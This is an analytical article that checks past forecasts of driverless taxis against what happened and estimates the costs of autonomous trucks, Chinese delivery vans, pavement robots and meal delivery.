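Learning curves should bring further savings. In many industries, unit costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. If Waymo's driving equipment costs $20,000 a car after 4,000 cars and falls by 20 percent with each doubling, it would cost about $6,600 after 128,000, saving about $0.09 a paid mile. Cutting the share of miles driven empty from 48 to 20 percent would save $0.40 a paid mile, but rush-hour demand doesn't even out predictably as production grows.

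Waymo is the forecasters' best evidence. Keeney recalls that people used to ask ARK whether the technology was possible at all, and Waymo now runs cars with nobody in the front seats. Of everything the forecasts assume, removing the driver is worth the most money, and Waymo has shown that it can be done with lidar, radar and mapped streets. Tesla's driverless record is still too short to show whether a $30,000 car with only cameras can be as safe.

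If Tesla's cars turn out to need more sensors to drive themselves, the long-run price of a ride would hardly change. Adding $5,000 of sensors to a car that lasts 400,000 miles raises the cost of a paid mile by less than two cents. Tesla would lose much more from the delay, because it would have to redesign the car, retrain the software and build a new safety record while Waymo kept adding cars.

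## How have earlier forecasts turned out?

The forecasts from ARK and Goldman Sachs are mostly for the 2030s, so nobody can check them yet. But carmakers, taxi companies and analysts made similar forecasts between 2016 and 2020, and many of the years they named have now passed.

A forecast of cheap driverless travel can be wrong because driverless operation starts late, the fleet is smaller than expected, or a mile costs more than expected even once the cars exist. The table scores these errors separately because a company that was three years late but right about cost has earned some trust in its next cost estimate but little in its next date. The cost outcomes are the rough estimates above, before overhead. RethinkX is a think tank that forecasts how quickly new technologies displace old ones.

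| Forecast | Start of driverless operation | Fleet | Cost per mile | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides by 2021; people still drive nearly all of them | A billion rides a year by 2025; Waymo gives about 26 million | No figure | Fleet |
| RethinkX, 2017 | Widespread approval in 2021; still city by city | 26 million cars in 2030; about 6,000 now | $0.16 per driven mile; about $0.60 for Waymo's van | Fleet |
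| General Motors, 2017 | 2019; Cruise managed it in 2022 | No figure | Under $1 per paid mile by 2025; $1.34 to $1.82 for Waymo's Jaguars | Date |
| Waymo, 2018 | 2018; opened to the public in 2020 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars by about 2022; 4,000 cars of all kinds now | No figure | Fleet |
| Musk, 2019 | 2020; January 2026 | Over a million in 2020; 1,000 to 1,300 now | Under $0.18 per driven mile; perhaps $0.45 for a Cybercab | Fleet |
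| Nunes and Hernandez, 2020 | No date | No figure | $1.60 to $6.00 per paid mile; $1.15 to $1.96 at Waymo | Cost, too high |

### Dates

Forecasters were nearly right about when driverless taxis would first carry the public. Musk predicted 2020 and RethinkX 2021, and Waymo opened its service in Phoenix in 2020. But forecasters were wrong about how quickly such taxis would spread, and most companies were wrong about when they would run their own.

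General Motors told investors in November 2017 that it would have driverless taxi fleets in 2019, according to Insurance Journal's *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019* (2017). Its subsidiary Cruise first carried the public without a driver in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis in 2024. Waymo expected to open a service in 2018 and was about two years late.

Musk has made by far the most forecasts. In October 2016 he said that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls. Tesla missed that date, and in February 2018 he said the drive would happen in six months at most. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In May 2017 he thought drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years, and in January 2021 he expected the car to drive more reliably than a person by the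 end of the year. If he had based these forecasts on a count of the problems left to solve, the predicted wait should have shrunk much faster.

Elon Musk made his best-known forecast in April 2019, at a presentation for investors. He expected that owners would be able to stop watching the road by about the second quarter of 2020, and that Tesla taxis "with no one in them" would run that year, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019). He admitted at the time that he had missed deadlines before. Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day* gives a timeline of missed deadlines going back to 2015.

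Tesla launched its taxis in June 2025 at a flat $4.20 a ride (Condon, 2025, *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee*). The first rides without safety monitors came in January 2026, more than five years late.

Musk's forecasts for Tesla's taxis have become more accurate as the dates have got nearer. In October 2024 he expected unsupervised driving in Texas and California during 2025. Tesla missed that by three weeks in Texas, where only its taxis could drive unsupervised. In California it still needs a permit, which a Barclays analyst quoted by Axios in January thought could take until 2027. In January 2025 Musk promised paid rides in Austin that June, and Tesla delivered them, although with monitors aboard.

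His forecasts for customers' own cars have not become more accurate. In April 2025 he was confident people would be able to sleep in their Teslas in many American cities by the end of that year. That July he said owners would "confidently" be able to add their cars to the taxi fleet in 2026. With less than a month of 2026 left, no owner can do so.

### Fleets

Musk also predicted in April 2019 that within about 15 months "we'll have over a million robo-taxis on the road", as the magazine Entrepreneur quoted him. He gave such a large number because Tesla was about to have a million cars with its new self-driving computer, so it would only have to send its customers' cars a software update instead of building a taxi fleet. But the software wasn't ready, and the computer, Hardware 3, also needs replacing.

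In March 2018, Waymo promised up to 20,000 electric Jaguars "in the next few years" (*Meet our newest self-driving vehicle*, 2018). Jaguar Land Rover (2018) expected to build them in the first two years of production, and Fortune (2018) reported that they would start joining the fleet in 2020. Two months later, Waymo agreed to buy up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. According to Fortune (2018), it had received 600 by then and gave no date for the rest. Waymo retired its minivans in 2023, and its whole fleet is now about a twentieth of the 82,000 vehicles that the two deals allowed for.

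An "up to" figure is a maximum rather than a forecast, and a company loses little by setting it high. Uber announced in 2017 that it would buy up to 24,000 Volvos for a self-driving fleet, according to The Robot Report. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020.

Waymo's 2018 plan was also too optimistic about how many rides each car would give. The company expected 20,000 Jaguars to give about a million rides a day, or 50 each. In California this September, its cars averaged about 24. If average trip length and the share of miles driven empty stayed at current levels, a car giving 50 rides a day would drive about 400 miles. That would take 20 hours at 20 miles an hour, plus several stops to charge.

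In *The Third Transportation Revolution* (2016), Lyft co-founder John Zimmer predicted that driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years and that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major American cities by 2025. Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016) reports that he expected every Lyft ride to be driverless within ten years, which means by now. A set of Lyft slides forecast a billion electric driverless rides a year by 2025, nearly 40 times as many as Waymo gives today.

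RethinkX made an even bolder forecast. In *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030*, Arbib and Seba (2017) predicted that driverless fleets would provide 95 percent of American passenger miles within ten years of regulators approving the cars, which they expected in 2021. In 2026, driverless taxis provide less than 0.01 percent of those miles. The forecast for 2030 isn't due yet, but meeting it would mean going from about 6,000 cars to 26 million in four years, which takes 12 doublings, or one every four months. Waymo plans to go from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months, doubling every six months, which would be very fast for a company that has to buy and equip each car.

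Errors in fleet size can be compared with errors in dates by working out how many years late the fleet will reach the promised size. If Waymo has 20,000 cars at the end of 2027, it will have reached that number more than five years late, whereas its first driverless rides were two years late. If Tesla doubled its taxi fleet every six months, it would have a million taxis in late 2031, 11 years after Musk's date. Whether measured in multiples or in years, the fleet was the largest error in most of the forecasts that gave a number.

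### Costs

The cost forecasts were also too low, but by a smaller margin. Musk's figure of under $0.18 a mile was the cost of running the car, not the fare, according to SlashGear's *Tesla's 2020 Robotaxi plan is peak Elon Musk*. Tesla assumed that half the miles would be driven empty, according to Teslarati, so each paid mile would cost under $0.36. A fare of $1 a mile would leave about the $0.65 gross profit per mile that Musk promised.

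The assumed share of empty miles was good, close to Waymo's recent share in California, but the assumptions about the car look much worse. Musk said a Model 3 taxi cost less than $38,000 and that Tesla was designing its cars to last a million miles, which comes to less than $0.04 a mile. If the same car lasts 300,000 miles, it costs nearly $0.13 a mile. Musk's estimate for the Cybercab, about $0.20 a mile, is slightly lower than his 2019 figure adjusted for inflation, and Tesla still hasn't published the costs needed to check it.

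RethinkX's itemized costs come to about 44 cents less than the estimate of $0.60 per driven mile for Waymo's new van. The vehicle accounts for 19 cents of the gap, because RethinkX assumed the equivalent of a $30,000 car lasting 500,000 miles. Another 17 cents are for cleaning, depots and remote staff, which RethinkX didn't list, although its 2.6-cent platform fee may cover some of that. Electricity, repairs and insurance make up the rest. RethinkX also treated a passenger mile as costing the same as a vehicle mile, which leaves out empty driving. Even its most conservative case, 24.5 cents or about 33 cents in today's money, was too low.

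General Motors' forecast came closest. Its chief financial officer said the company could cut the cost of a ride, then about $2.50 a mile, by 40 percent, which gives the opening figure of $1.50 in Transport Topics' *General Motors Says Self-Driving Taxi Fleets Coming in 2019*. The company expected the cost to be "well under" $1 by 2025, partly because it would make its own lidar, according to Fortune (2017). With the share of empty miles that Waymo had in late 2025, Waymo's Jaguars cost about $1.34 to $1.82 per paid mile. A 2017 dollar is worth about $1.30 in 2025 money, so the Jaguars cost about $1.03 to $1.40 per paid mile in 2017 money, and Waymo's newer van costs less than $1.

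Forecast costs ranged from roughly right to four times too low, while forecast fleets were five to several hundred times too large. The comparison makes the cost forecasts look somewhat better than they were, because the estimates of actual costs leave out overhead. The two errors are connected, because a forecaster who expects a million cars will also expect to pay almost nothing per mile for engineers and maps.

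### Forecasts that were too gloomy

Some forecasts were too pessimistic. At the April 2019 presentation, Musk called lidar "expensive and unnecessary" and predicted that his rivals were "all going to dump" it. Waymo, Zoox and the large Chinese fleets all still use lidar, which has become cheaper, as General Motors expected.

The table shows that Nunes and Hernandez were too pessimistic about cost. Some analysts who heard Musk's plan in 2019 doubted that it would ever happen. They were right that it would not happen in 2020 and, so far, they have been right about owners renting out their cars, but Tesla now runs taxis with no staff in the car.

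Other cautious forecasters have done well. In 2017 Moody's and IHS Automotive expected driverless taxis to spread more gradually than RethinkX did, Automotive Fleet reported. The mainstream view, which Arbib and Seba dismissed, was that people would go on buying cars and that change would take decades. So far that view has been right. But Arbib and Seba were right to criticise mainstream analysts for treating self-driving as a feature of private cars, because driverless operation came first in fleets. Zimmer had expected this too, arguing that owners wouldn't want to rent their cars to strangers and that passengers would want clean cars.

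Doubters' forecasts are harder to check because they seldom name a year, and a forecast like "not for a long time" can't be shown to be wrong. Anyone who predicted in 2020 that driverless taxis would still serve only one or two cities in 2026 was wrong, since Waymo alone serves about 14.

### Using the record

One way to use these misses is to compare how long each promise took with how long its maker said it would take. General Motors named a date about two years away and took four. Waymo's 20,000 cars were to take about four years and will take nearly ten if its current plan succeeds. Musk allowed at most 20 months for driverless taxis, and they took 81. These waits were two to four times as long as promised, so a reasonable starting point for a new forecast is to multiply its stated wait by two to four. Tesla's target for selling cars that drive themselves without supervision is about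 six months away, so this method would put those sales between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028.

That is probably too generous, because the multiplier is based mostly on things that eventually happened. In December 2015, Musk promised that within two years a car would drive itself anywhere for its owner, and 11 years later this has still not happened.

A simple rule from probability gives a second estimate. If an event has failed to happen in each of *n* attempts, and nothing else is known, the chance that it happens next time is 1/(*n* + 2). After ten missed years, that is one in 12, or about 8 percent for the next year. But Tesla now runs taxis without monitors in Texas and Florida, which is further evidence. Suppose Tesla would be four times as likely to have such a service if a version for owners were a year away as it would be otherwise. The odds then rise from 1:11 to 4:11, or a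 probability of about 27 percent. Reasonable people could choose two or ten instead of four, and most of the disagreement about Tesla's next date is about that choice.

This is still a small sample, and people remember these forecasts because they were bold. Suppose 100 analysts in 2017 had guessed when driverless taxis would be common, with half guessing too early and half too late. If journalists quoted only the ten with the earliest dates, every remembered forecast would be too early, even though the group was unbiased. The real forecasts also weren't independent. Nearly all of them date from the same few years of enthusiasm, and several came from companies addressing investors, so five misses may provide only as much evidence as one or two independent ones.

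A missed date also does not show that a technology will never arrive. Someone in 2019 might have given Tesla's driverless taxis a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2020, a 40 percent chance of arriving in the ten years after that, and a 10 percent chance of never arriving. When 2020 ended without them, the chance of never should have risen to 20 percent, and by the end of 2025, with half of the ten years gone, to 33 percent. That growing doubt would have been justified, even though the taxis started three weeks into 2026.

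## Does the gap also affect forecasts for goods delivery?

The lack of a driverless car for private buyers weakens forecasts of cheap delivery much less. These forecasts also assume that no driver is needed, but the vehicles would belong to haulage firms, shops and courier companies, which already have depots, mechanics and dispatchers. The forecasts depend more on whether these firms can run driverless vehicles in large numbers, and on how much of a courier's work remains once nobody has to drive.

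Goods are easier to carry than people in some ways. A parcel doesn't need a smooth ride, a seat or an airbag, so the vehicle can be small and slow. A 100-pound robot moving at 4 miles an hour has about 1/1,500 as much energy in a collision as a two-ton car at 25. Freight routes also repeat. A truck that shuttles between two warehouses needs software for one highway and a few exits, while a taxi customer may ask for any address in the city.

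But somebody has to load goods such as a pizza into the car and carry them to the front door at the other end, whereas passengers do this themselves.

### Heavy trucks

Highway trucks don't have the advantage of low speed. A fully loaded one weighs up to 80,000 pounds and travels at 65 miles an hour, so it needs far more room to stop than a car does. Even so, Paxton (2026) observes in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* that driving along a known highway looks like a simple job to automate. He calls the industry of the early 2020s a graveyard of failed startups and sees the first signs of recovery in 2026.

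The developer Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. It then added a route of about 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. The drive takes about ten hours. Federal rules make a human driver rest for ten hours after 11 at the wheel, but a driverless truck can turn round as soon as someone has loaded it.

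A couple of weeks after the launch, Paccar, which makes Aurora's first trucks, asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs. In July 2026 Paccar's chief executive said the company still had no plans to remove drivers, according to TTNews' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Aurora got around this by buying trucks from another maker, International, and paying the engineering firm Roush to convert them. On July 29 it had 25 trucks operating, only a handful of them Internationals, and expected to have a couple of hundred by the end of the year. Roush aims to be converting trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by then, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

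Paxton reports that Aurora's trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026, many of them presumably with an observer aboard. Heavy trucks in America are in a fatal crash about once every 60 million miles. By the rule of three, even 440,000 miles without a fatal crash would show only that the rate is below one per 147,000 miles, a limit about 400 times the rate for heavy trucks. Two hundred trucks each driving 200,000 miles a year would need four and a half years without a fatal crash to show that they were no worse than human drivers.

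Kodiak, a Californian rival, runs more trucks with empty cabs, but in an easier setting. It has hauled for Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, the oil region of Texas and New Mexico, since December 2024. By the end of September 2026, 37 customer trucks there had done about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026), which summarises Kodiak's latest safety report. The trucks move slowly, so these hours are weak evidence about highway driving.

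In September, Kodiak's trucks still carried a safety observer on Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston. They were finishing the run without the observer taking control, and Kodiak planned to remove the observer by the end of the year (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*, 2026). IKEA is to be the first customer, after a four-year pilot (Berthiaume, *Ikea to debut autonomous middle-mile delivery*, 2026). Kodiak was still preparing for the launch in early December (Fisher, *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight*, 2026; Guthrie, *Kodiak publishes Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment for driverless trucks*, 2026).

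The safety report is Kodiak's first since 2020, when it had ten trucks, each with a safety driver. Kodiak's readiness score is the share of claims and evidence in its highway safety case that are "materially complete". Kodiak AI (2026) gave the score as 84 percent in February and 93 percent at the end of August, and by the end of October it was 99 percent. Kodiak says it won't launch until the safety case is finished, which is a useful commitment. But the score only measures how much of the work is finished, so even at 99 percent, one open item could matter more than all the rest.

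| Operation | Trucks | Route | Anyone in the cab | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 25 in July 2026, about 200 planned by year-end | Dallas–Houston, Fort Worth–El Paso | Observers in the Paccar trucks; the Internationals can run empty | 440,000 miles by June |
| Kodiak, oilfields | 37 | Permian Basin | Nobody | 58,000 paid hours by September |
| Kodiak, highway | Not published | Dallas–Houston | Safety observer | No driverless service yet |

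Mogg (2026) reported in October, in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*, that some heavy trucks on Texas roads have no backup driver. These trucks number only in the dozens or low hundreds.

### What a truck-mile could cost

The American Transportation Research Institute, an industry body, put the cost of running a truck at about $2.26 a mile in 2024. Roughly $1.00 of that was the driver's pay and benefits.

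CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) gives Aurora's published price targets as more than $2.00 a mile for a full service, in which Aurora controls and insures the truck, and more than $0.85 for a subscription, in which the customer supplies the truck and Aurora supplies the driving. A haulier who pays $0.85 a mile for the subscription instead of $1.00 for a driver cuts the total cost to $2.11, a saving of 7 percent, which is too small for customers to notice in the price of delivered goods such as a sofa.

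The saving grows if the truck runs longer hours. Aurora Innovation (2025) told investors that its busiest truck had covered nearly 18,000 miles in one month, and that it was confident its trucks could run twice the industry's average yearly mileage. Truck and trailer payments cost about $0.39 a mile, so doubling the mileage could save up to another $0.19 a mile and bring the total cost to about $1.92. The actual saving would be smaller, because trucks wear out with distance as well as age.

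Aurora expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each. At $2.00 a mile, the trucks would have to average 200,000 miles a year each. The busiest truck's best month was equivalent to 216,000 miles a year. So the average truck would have to drive nearly as much all year as the busiest truck did in its best month.

Older forecasts predict much larger savings. In 2018 the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that full autonomy would cut a truck's operating costs by about 45 percent. On today's costs that is $1.02 a mile, which equals the entire cost of the driver, so fuel savings and longer operating hours would have to cover the software, sensors and remote staff. ARK Invest has forecast $0.03 per ton-mile for electric driverless trucks, against $0.12 for trucks with drivers. With 18 tons aboard that is $0.54 a mile, so the forecast requires a truck's other costs to fall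 by more than half from today's level, in addition to eliminating the driver's pay.

Development costs are another obstacle. Aurora spent $211 million on research and development in the second quarter of 2026 and had revenue of $2 million. At $0.85 a mile, a subscribed truck driving 200,000 miles a year would bring in $170,000, so Aurora would need about 5,000 of them to cover research and development at that rate, even if serving them cost nothing. Hirschbach, a large carrier, plans to put 500 trucks into service in 2027 and 2028.

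Freight has one clear advantage over taxis. American trucks run empty for about 17 percent of their miles, less than half the share for Waymo's taxis in California.

### Vans and cars on the road

Two former Google engineers started Nuro in 2016 to deliver goods, which looked easier than carrying passengers. It built a small delivery vehicle with no room for a person, and in 2020 it won the first federal exemption of its kind, which let it leave out the windshield. Nuro carried pizzas for Domino's and groceries for Kroger, then cut staff twice, stopped building vehicles and switched to licensing its software. In 2025 Uber agreed to put that software into at least 20,000 Lucid taxis.

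Waymo's taxis have carried some Uber Eats orders in Phoenix since 2024 and began carrying DoorDash orders there in late 2025. The customer gets a phone alert, walks out to the car and opens the trunk. Deliveries could use cars that would otherwise wait empty, though people tend to order dinner around the time taxis are busiest. Waymo doesn't publish how many deliveries it makes.

China has gone much further. Neolix and Zelos make small vans with no cab, which run at modest speeds between courier depots and neighbourhood parcel stations. Neolix said in late 2025 that it had delivered more than 10,000 vans. Zelos took over the driverless van business of Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company, in early 2026, and the combined fleet was reportedly over 20,000. These totals are about a year old and may include vans that no longer work, but together they are more than seven times the size of Waymo's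 fleet.

The vans are also cheap. In 2025 Zelos offered a model for 19,800 yuan, about $2,800, plus about $250 a month for the driving software. Over three years that comes to roughly $330 a month, while a driver at $5 an hour would cost about $1,000 a month. Removing the driver saves money because depot workers already load the van and parcel station staff already unload it, then either deliver the parcels on foot or wait for customers to collect them.

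Neolix and Zelos have not published crash and mileage records comparable to Waymo's. Chinese social media has plenty of videos of such vans driving through wet cement or dragging a fallen scooter. A van that makes these mistakes at 20 miles an hour is less dangerous than a truck making them on a highway, but it can still kill a cyclist. Outsiders also don't know how often remote staff steer the vans, so they can't say how many are driverless in the sense that no person is responsible for the driving.

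### Pavement robots

Pavement robots are knee-high machines that carry a bag or two of food along the sidewalk at walking pace. Starship, which two of Skype's founders started in 2014, had made more than 9 million deliveries by October 2025 with about 2,700 robots, many of them on university campuses. Serve Robotics, which came out of Uber's delivery business, reached 2,000 robots at the end of 2025, mostly in large American cities. Coco had made more than half a million deliveries by the middle of 2025 and had about 1,000 robots.

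The cost of robot delivery depends most on how much human help the robots need, and none of the three companies publishes that figure per trip. Coco began with people steering every robot remotely. A robot that travels a mile to the customer and a mile back at 3 miles an hour takes 40 minutes. If a remote driver costs $15 an hour and steers one robot at a time, that adds $10 to the delivery, more than most couriers earn for it. If one person can look after ten robots, the added cost is $1.

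One truck developer, PlusAI, does publish how often its trips need remote assistance. The company, which plans to launch in 2027, said that 85.2 percent of its trips in the first half of 2026 needed none, according to Walford. Starship, Serve and Coco could easily report the same measure.

### CostNav

Researchers usually score a delivery robot by whether it reaches its goal. *CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025) scores it by the money it makes or loses. If a robot arrives on time but swerves so hard that the soup spills, it succeeds on the usual measure, even though its owner has to refund the meal.

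They simulated a Segway delivery robot on a map of sidewalks 200 metres square, with pedestrians, construction sites and breakable objects, and had it deliver popcorn. Seven navigation programs each made 100 trips. The simulator recorded every collision and how hard it was, and the researchers turned the results into dollars using company filings, price lists and crash statistics. The sums are simple:

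profit per run = delivery fee × share of runs on time and intact − operating cost per run

deliveries needed to break even = upfront cost ÷ profit per run

The fee is $3.49. Operating cost covers electricity, repairs, refunds, injuries to pedestrians and damage to property. If each run loses money, the robot never breaks even, and each extra delivery adds to the loss.

All seven programs lost money. The table shows five of them. The other two almost never delivered anything.

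| Program | On time and intact | Food spoiled | Needed someone to rescue it | Profit per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANVAS | 70% | 10% | 20% | −$28.40 |
| Nav2 with GPS | 46% | 29% | 22% | −$37.34 |
| Nav2 with laser positioning | 43% | 12% | 33% | −$44.07 |
| ViNT | 10% | 0% | 36% | −$50.52 |
| NavDP | 0% | 0% | 9% | −$15.75 |

NavDP lost the least money because it barely moved. CANVAS, which learned from people steering the robot smoothly, did best among those that worked. It cost $30.85 per run to operate: $14.38 for injuries, $6.58 for repairs, $6.00 for property, $3.89 for refunds and 0.02 cents for electricity.

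Some of these estimates are rough. The entire $6.00 for property came from hitting building glass twice in 100 runs. The injury cost is scaled down by weight from car crashes, a crude way to price a bump from a robot. But Kim and colleagues point out that every program would still lose money if injuries cost nothing, and CANVAS would lose about $14 a run. They also tested CANVAS on a real robot, which completed five of eight deliveries and lost $19.65 a run. Eight trips are too few to confirm the 70 percent success rate.

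CANVAS would need to be far more reliable to break even. The study assumes that a robot makes 18,250 deliveries in two years, so the upfront cost of about $12,200 comes to $0.67 per delivery. To cover that from a $3.49 fee, all its failures would have to become about 11 times rarer, falling from three runs in ten to roughly one in 38. This estimate excludes the pay of remote staff.

None of this shows that Starship or Serve loses money on each delivery. The simulated trips averaged only 90 metres, and a company whose robots needed rescuing that often could hardly have made 9 million deliveries. CostNav tests research software under common conditions. Commercial operators keep their costs secret.

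### A $6 meal

Suppose a courier drives three miles, to the restaurant and then to the customer, at 20 miles an hour. He spends nine minutes driving, three collecting the food and three parking and walking to the door. At $20 an hour his time costs $5, and running his car costs another $1.

| Version | Driving time | Handover | Vehicle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier in his own car | $3.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $6.00 |
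| Driverless van, handover still costs the same | $0 | $2.00 | $1.80 | $3.80 |
| Same, at the $0.20 a mile forecast for the Cybercab | $0 | $2.00 | $0.60 | $2.60 |
| Restaurant loads, customer comes to the kerb | $0 | $1.00 | $1.80 | $2.80 |
| Driverless van with an attendant aboard | $3.00 | $2.00 | $1.80 | $6.80 |

The other driverless rows use the estimate for Waymo's new van, $0.60 a driven mile including remote staff. Removing the driving time takes $2.20 off the cost of delivering the meal. Cutting the cost of the van by two thirds takes off only another $1.20, because the handover still costs $2.00.

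Even $3.80 is optimistic, because a company can't hire someone for only the three minutes at a customer's door. The worker also has to get there, and if he rides in the van, the company pays him for the whole trip and the delivery costs more than before. In early 2026 DoorDash tested paying couriers in Atlanta to close the doors of Waymo cars that passengers had left open. One offer was reportedly $11.25 for a task that takes a second once the courier has reached the car.

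The cheap version therefore relies on the customer to collect the order from the vehicle. Many people would walk to the kerb to save $3, but someone on the twelfth floor with a sleeping baby might not. Pavement robots also need the customer to come out, although they can usually get closer to the entrance than a car can.

Forecasts of very cheap deliveries mostly leave out this work. Serve has talked of cutting the cost of a delivery to about $1. That requires robots that stay busy and need little help, and customers who come outside. ARK once estimated that a robot could carry goods for $0.06 a mile. At that price, the robot's two-mile round trip would cost 12 cents, less than a minute of restaurant staff time.

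Parcel delivery is harder still to automate. Julian Allen and colleagues at the University of Westminster found in 2018 that parcel vans in London were parked for about 60 percent of a typical round while their drivers walked from door to door, and a self-driving van would not do that part of the job. McKinsey forecast in 2016 that autonomous vehicles would eventually deliver about 80 percent of parcels, assuming vans fitted with lockers that customers would open themselves. It estimated that this could save up to about 40 percent in cities in rich countries, much less than the savings forecast for taxis.

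### Goods compared with private cars

There is better evidence for driverless parcel transport between depots than for driverless private cars. Tens of thousands of driverless vans carry parcels this way in China, and many belong to the courier firms that use them, but no private motorist owns a car that drives itself without supervision. On a smaller scale, Kodiak's customers own oilfield trucks that run with nobody in the cab. The vans and trucks both depend on repeated routes, low speeds and staff at each end, so they are little help in judging whether a family could send its car across town.

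Pavement robots have a long record of completed deliveries, but there are no published figures on how much human help they needed. Highway trucks are behind Waymo's taxis on almost every measure. Their fleets are smaller and they have driven less than 1/500 of the distance, though a few hundred trucks running day and night would quickly close some of that gap.

Forecasts of cheap delivery to the door are the weakest, and better driving software wouldn't fix them. They are only plausible if customers will come outside, or if a machine can climb stairs and ring a bell for less than the $1 that the courier's three minutes cost.
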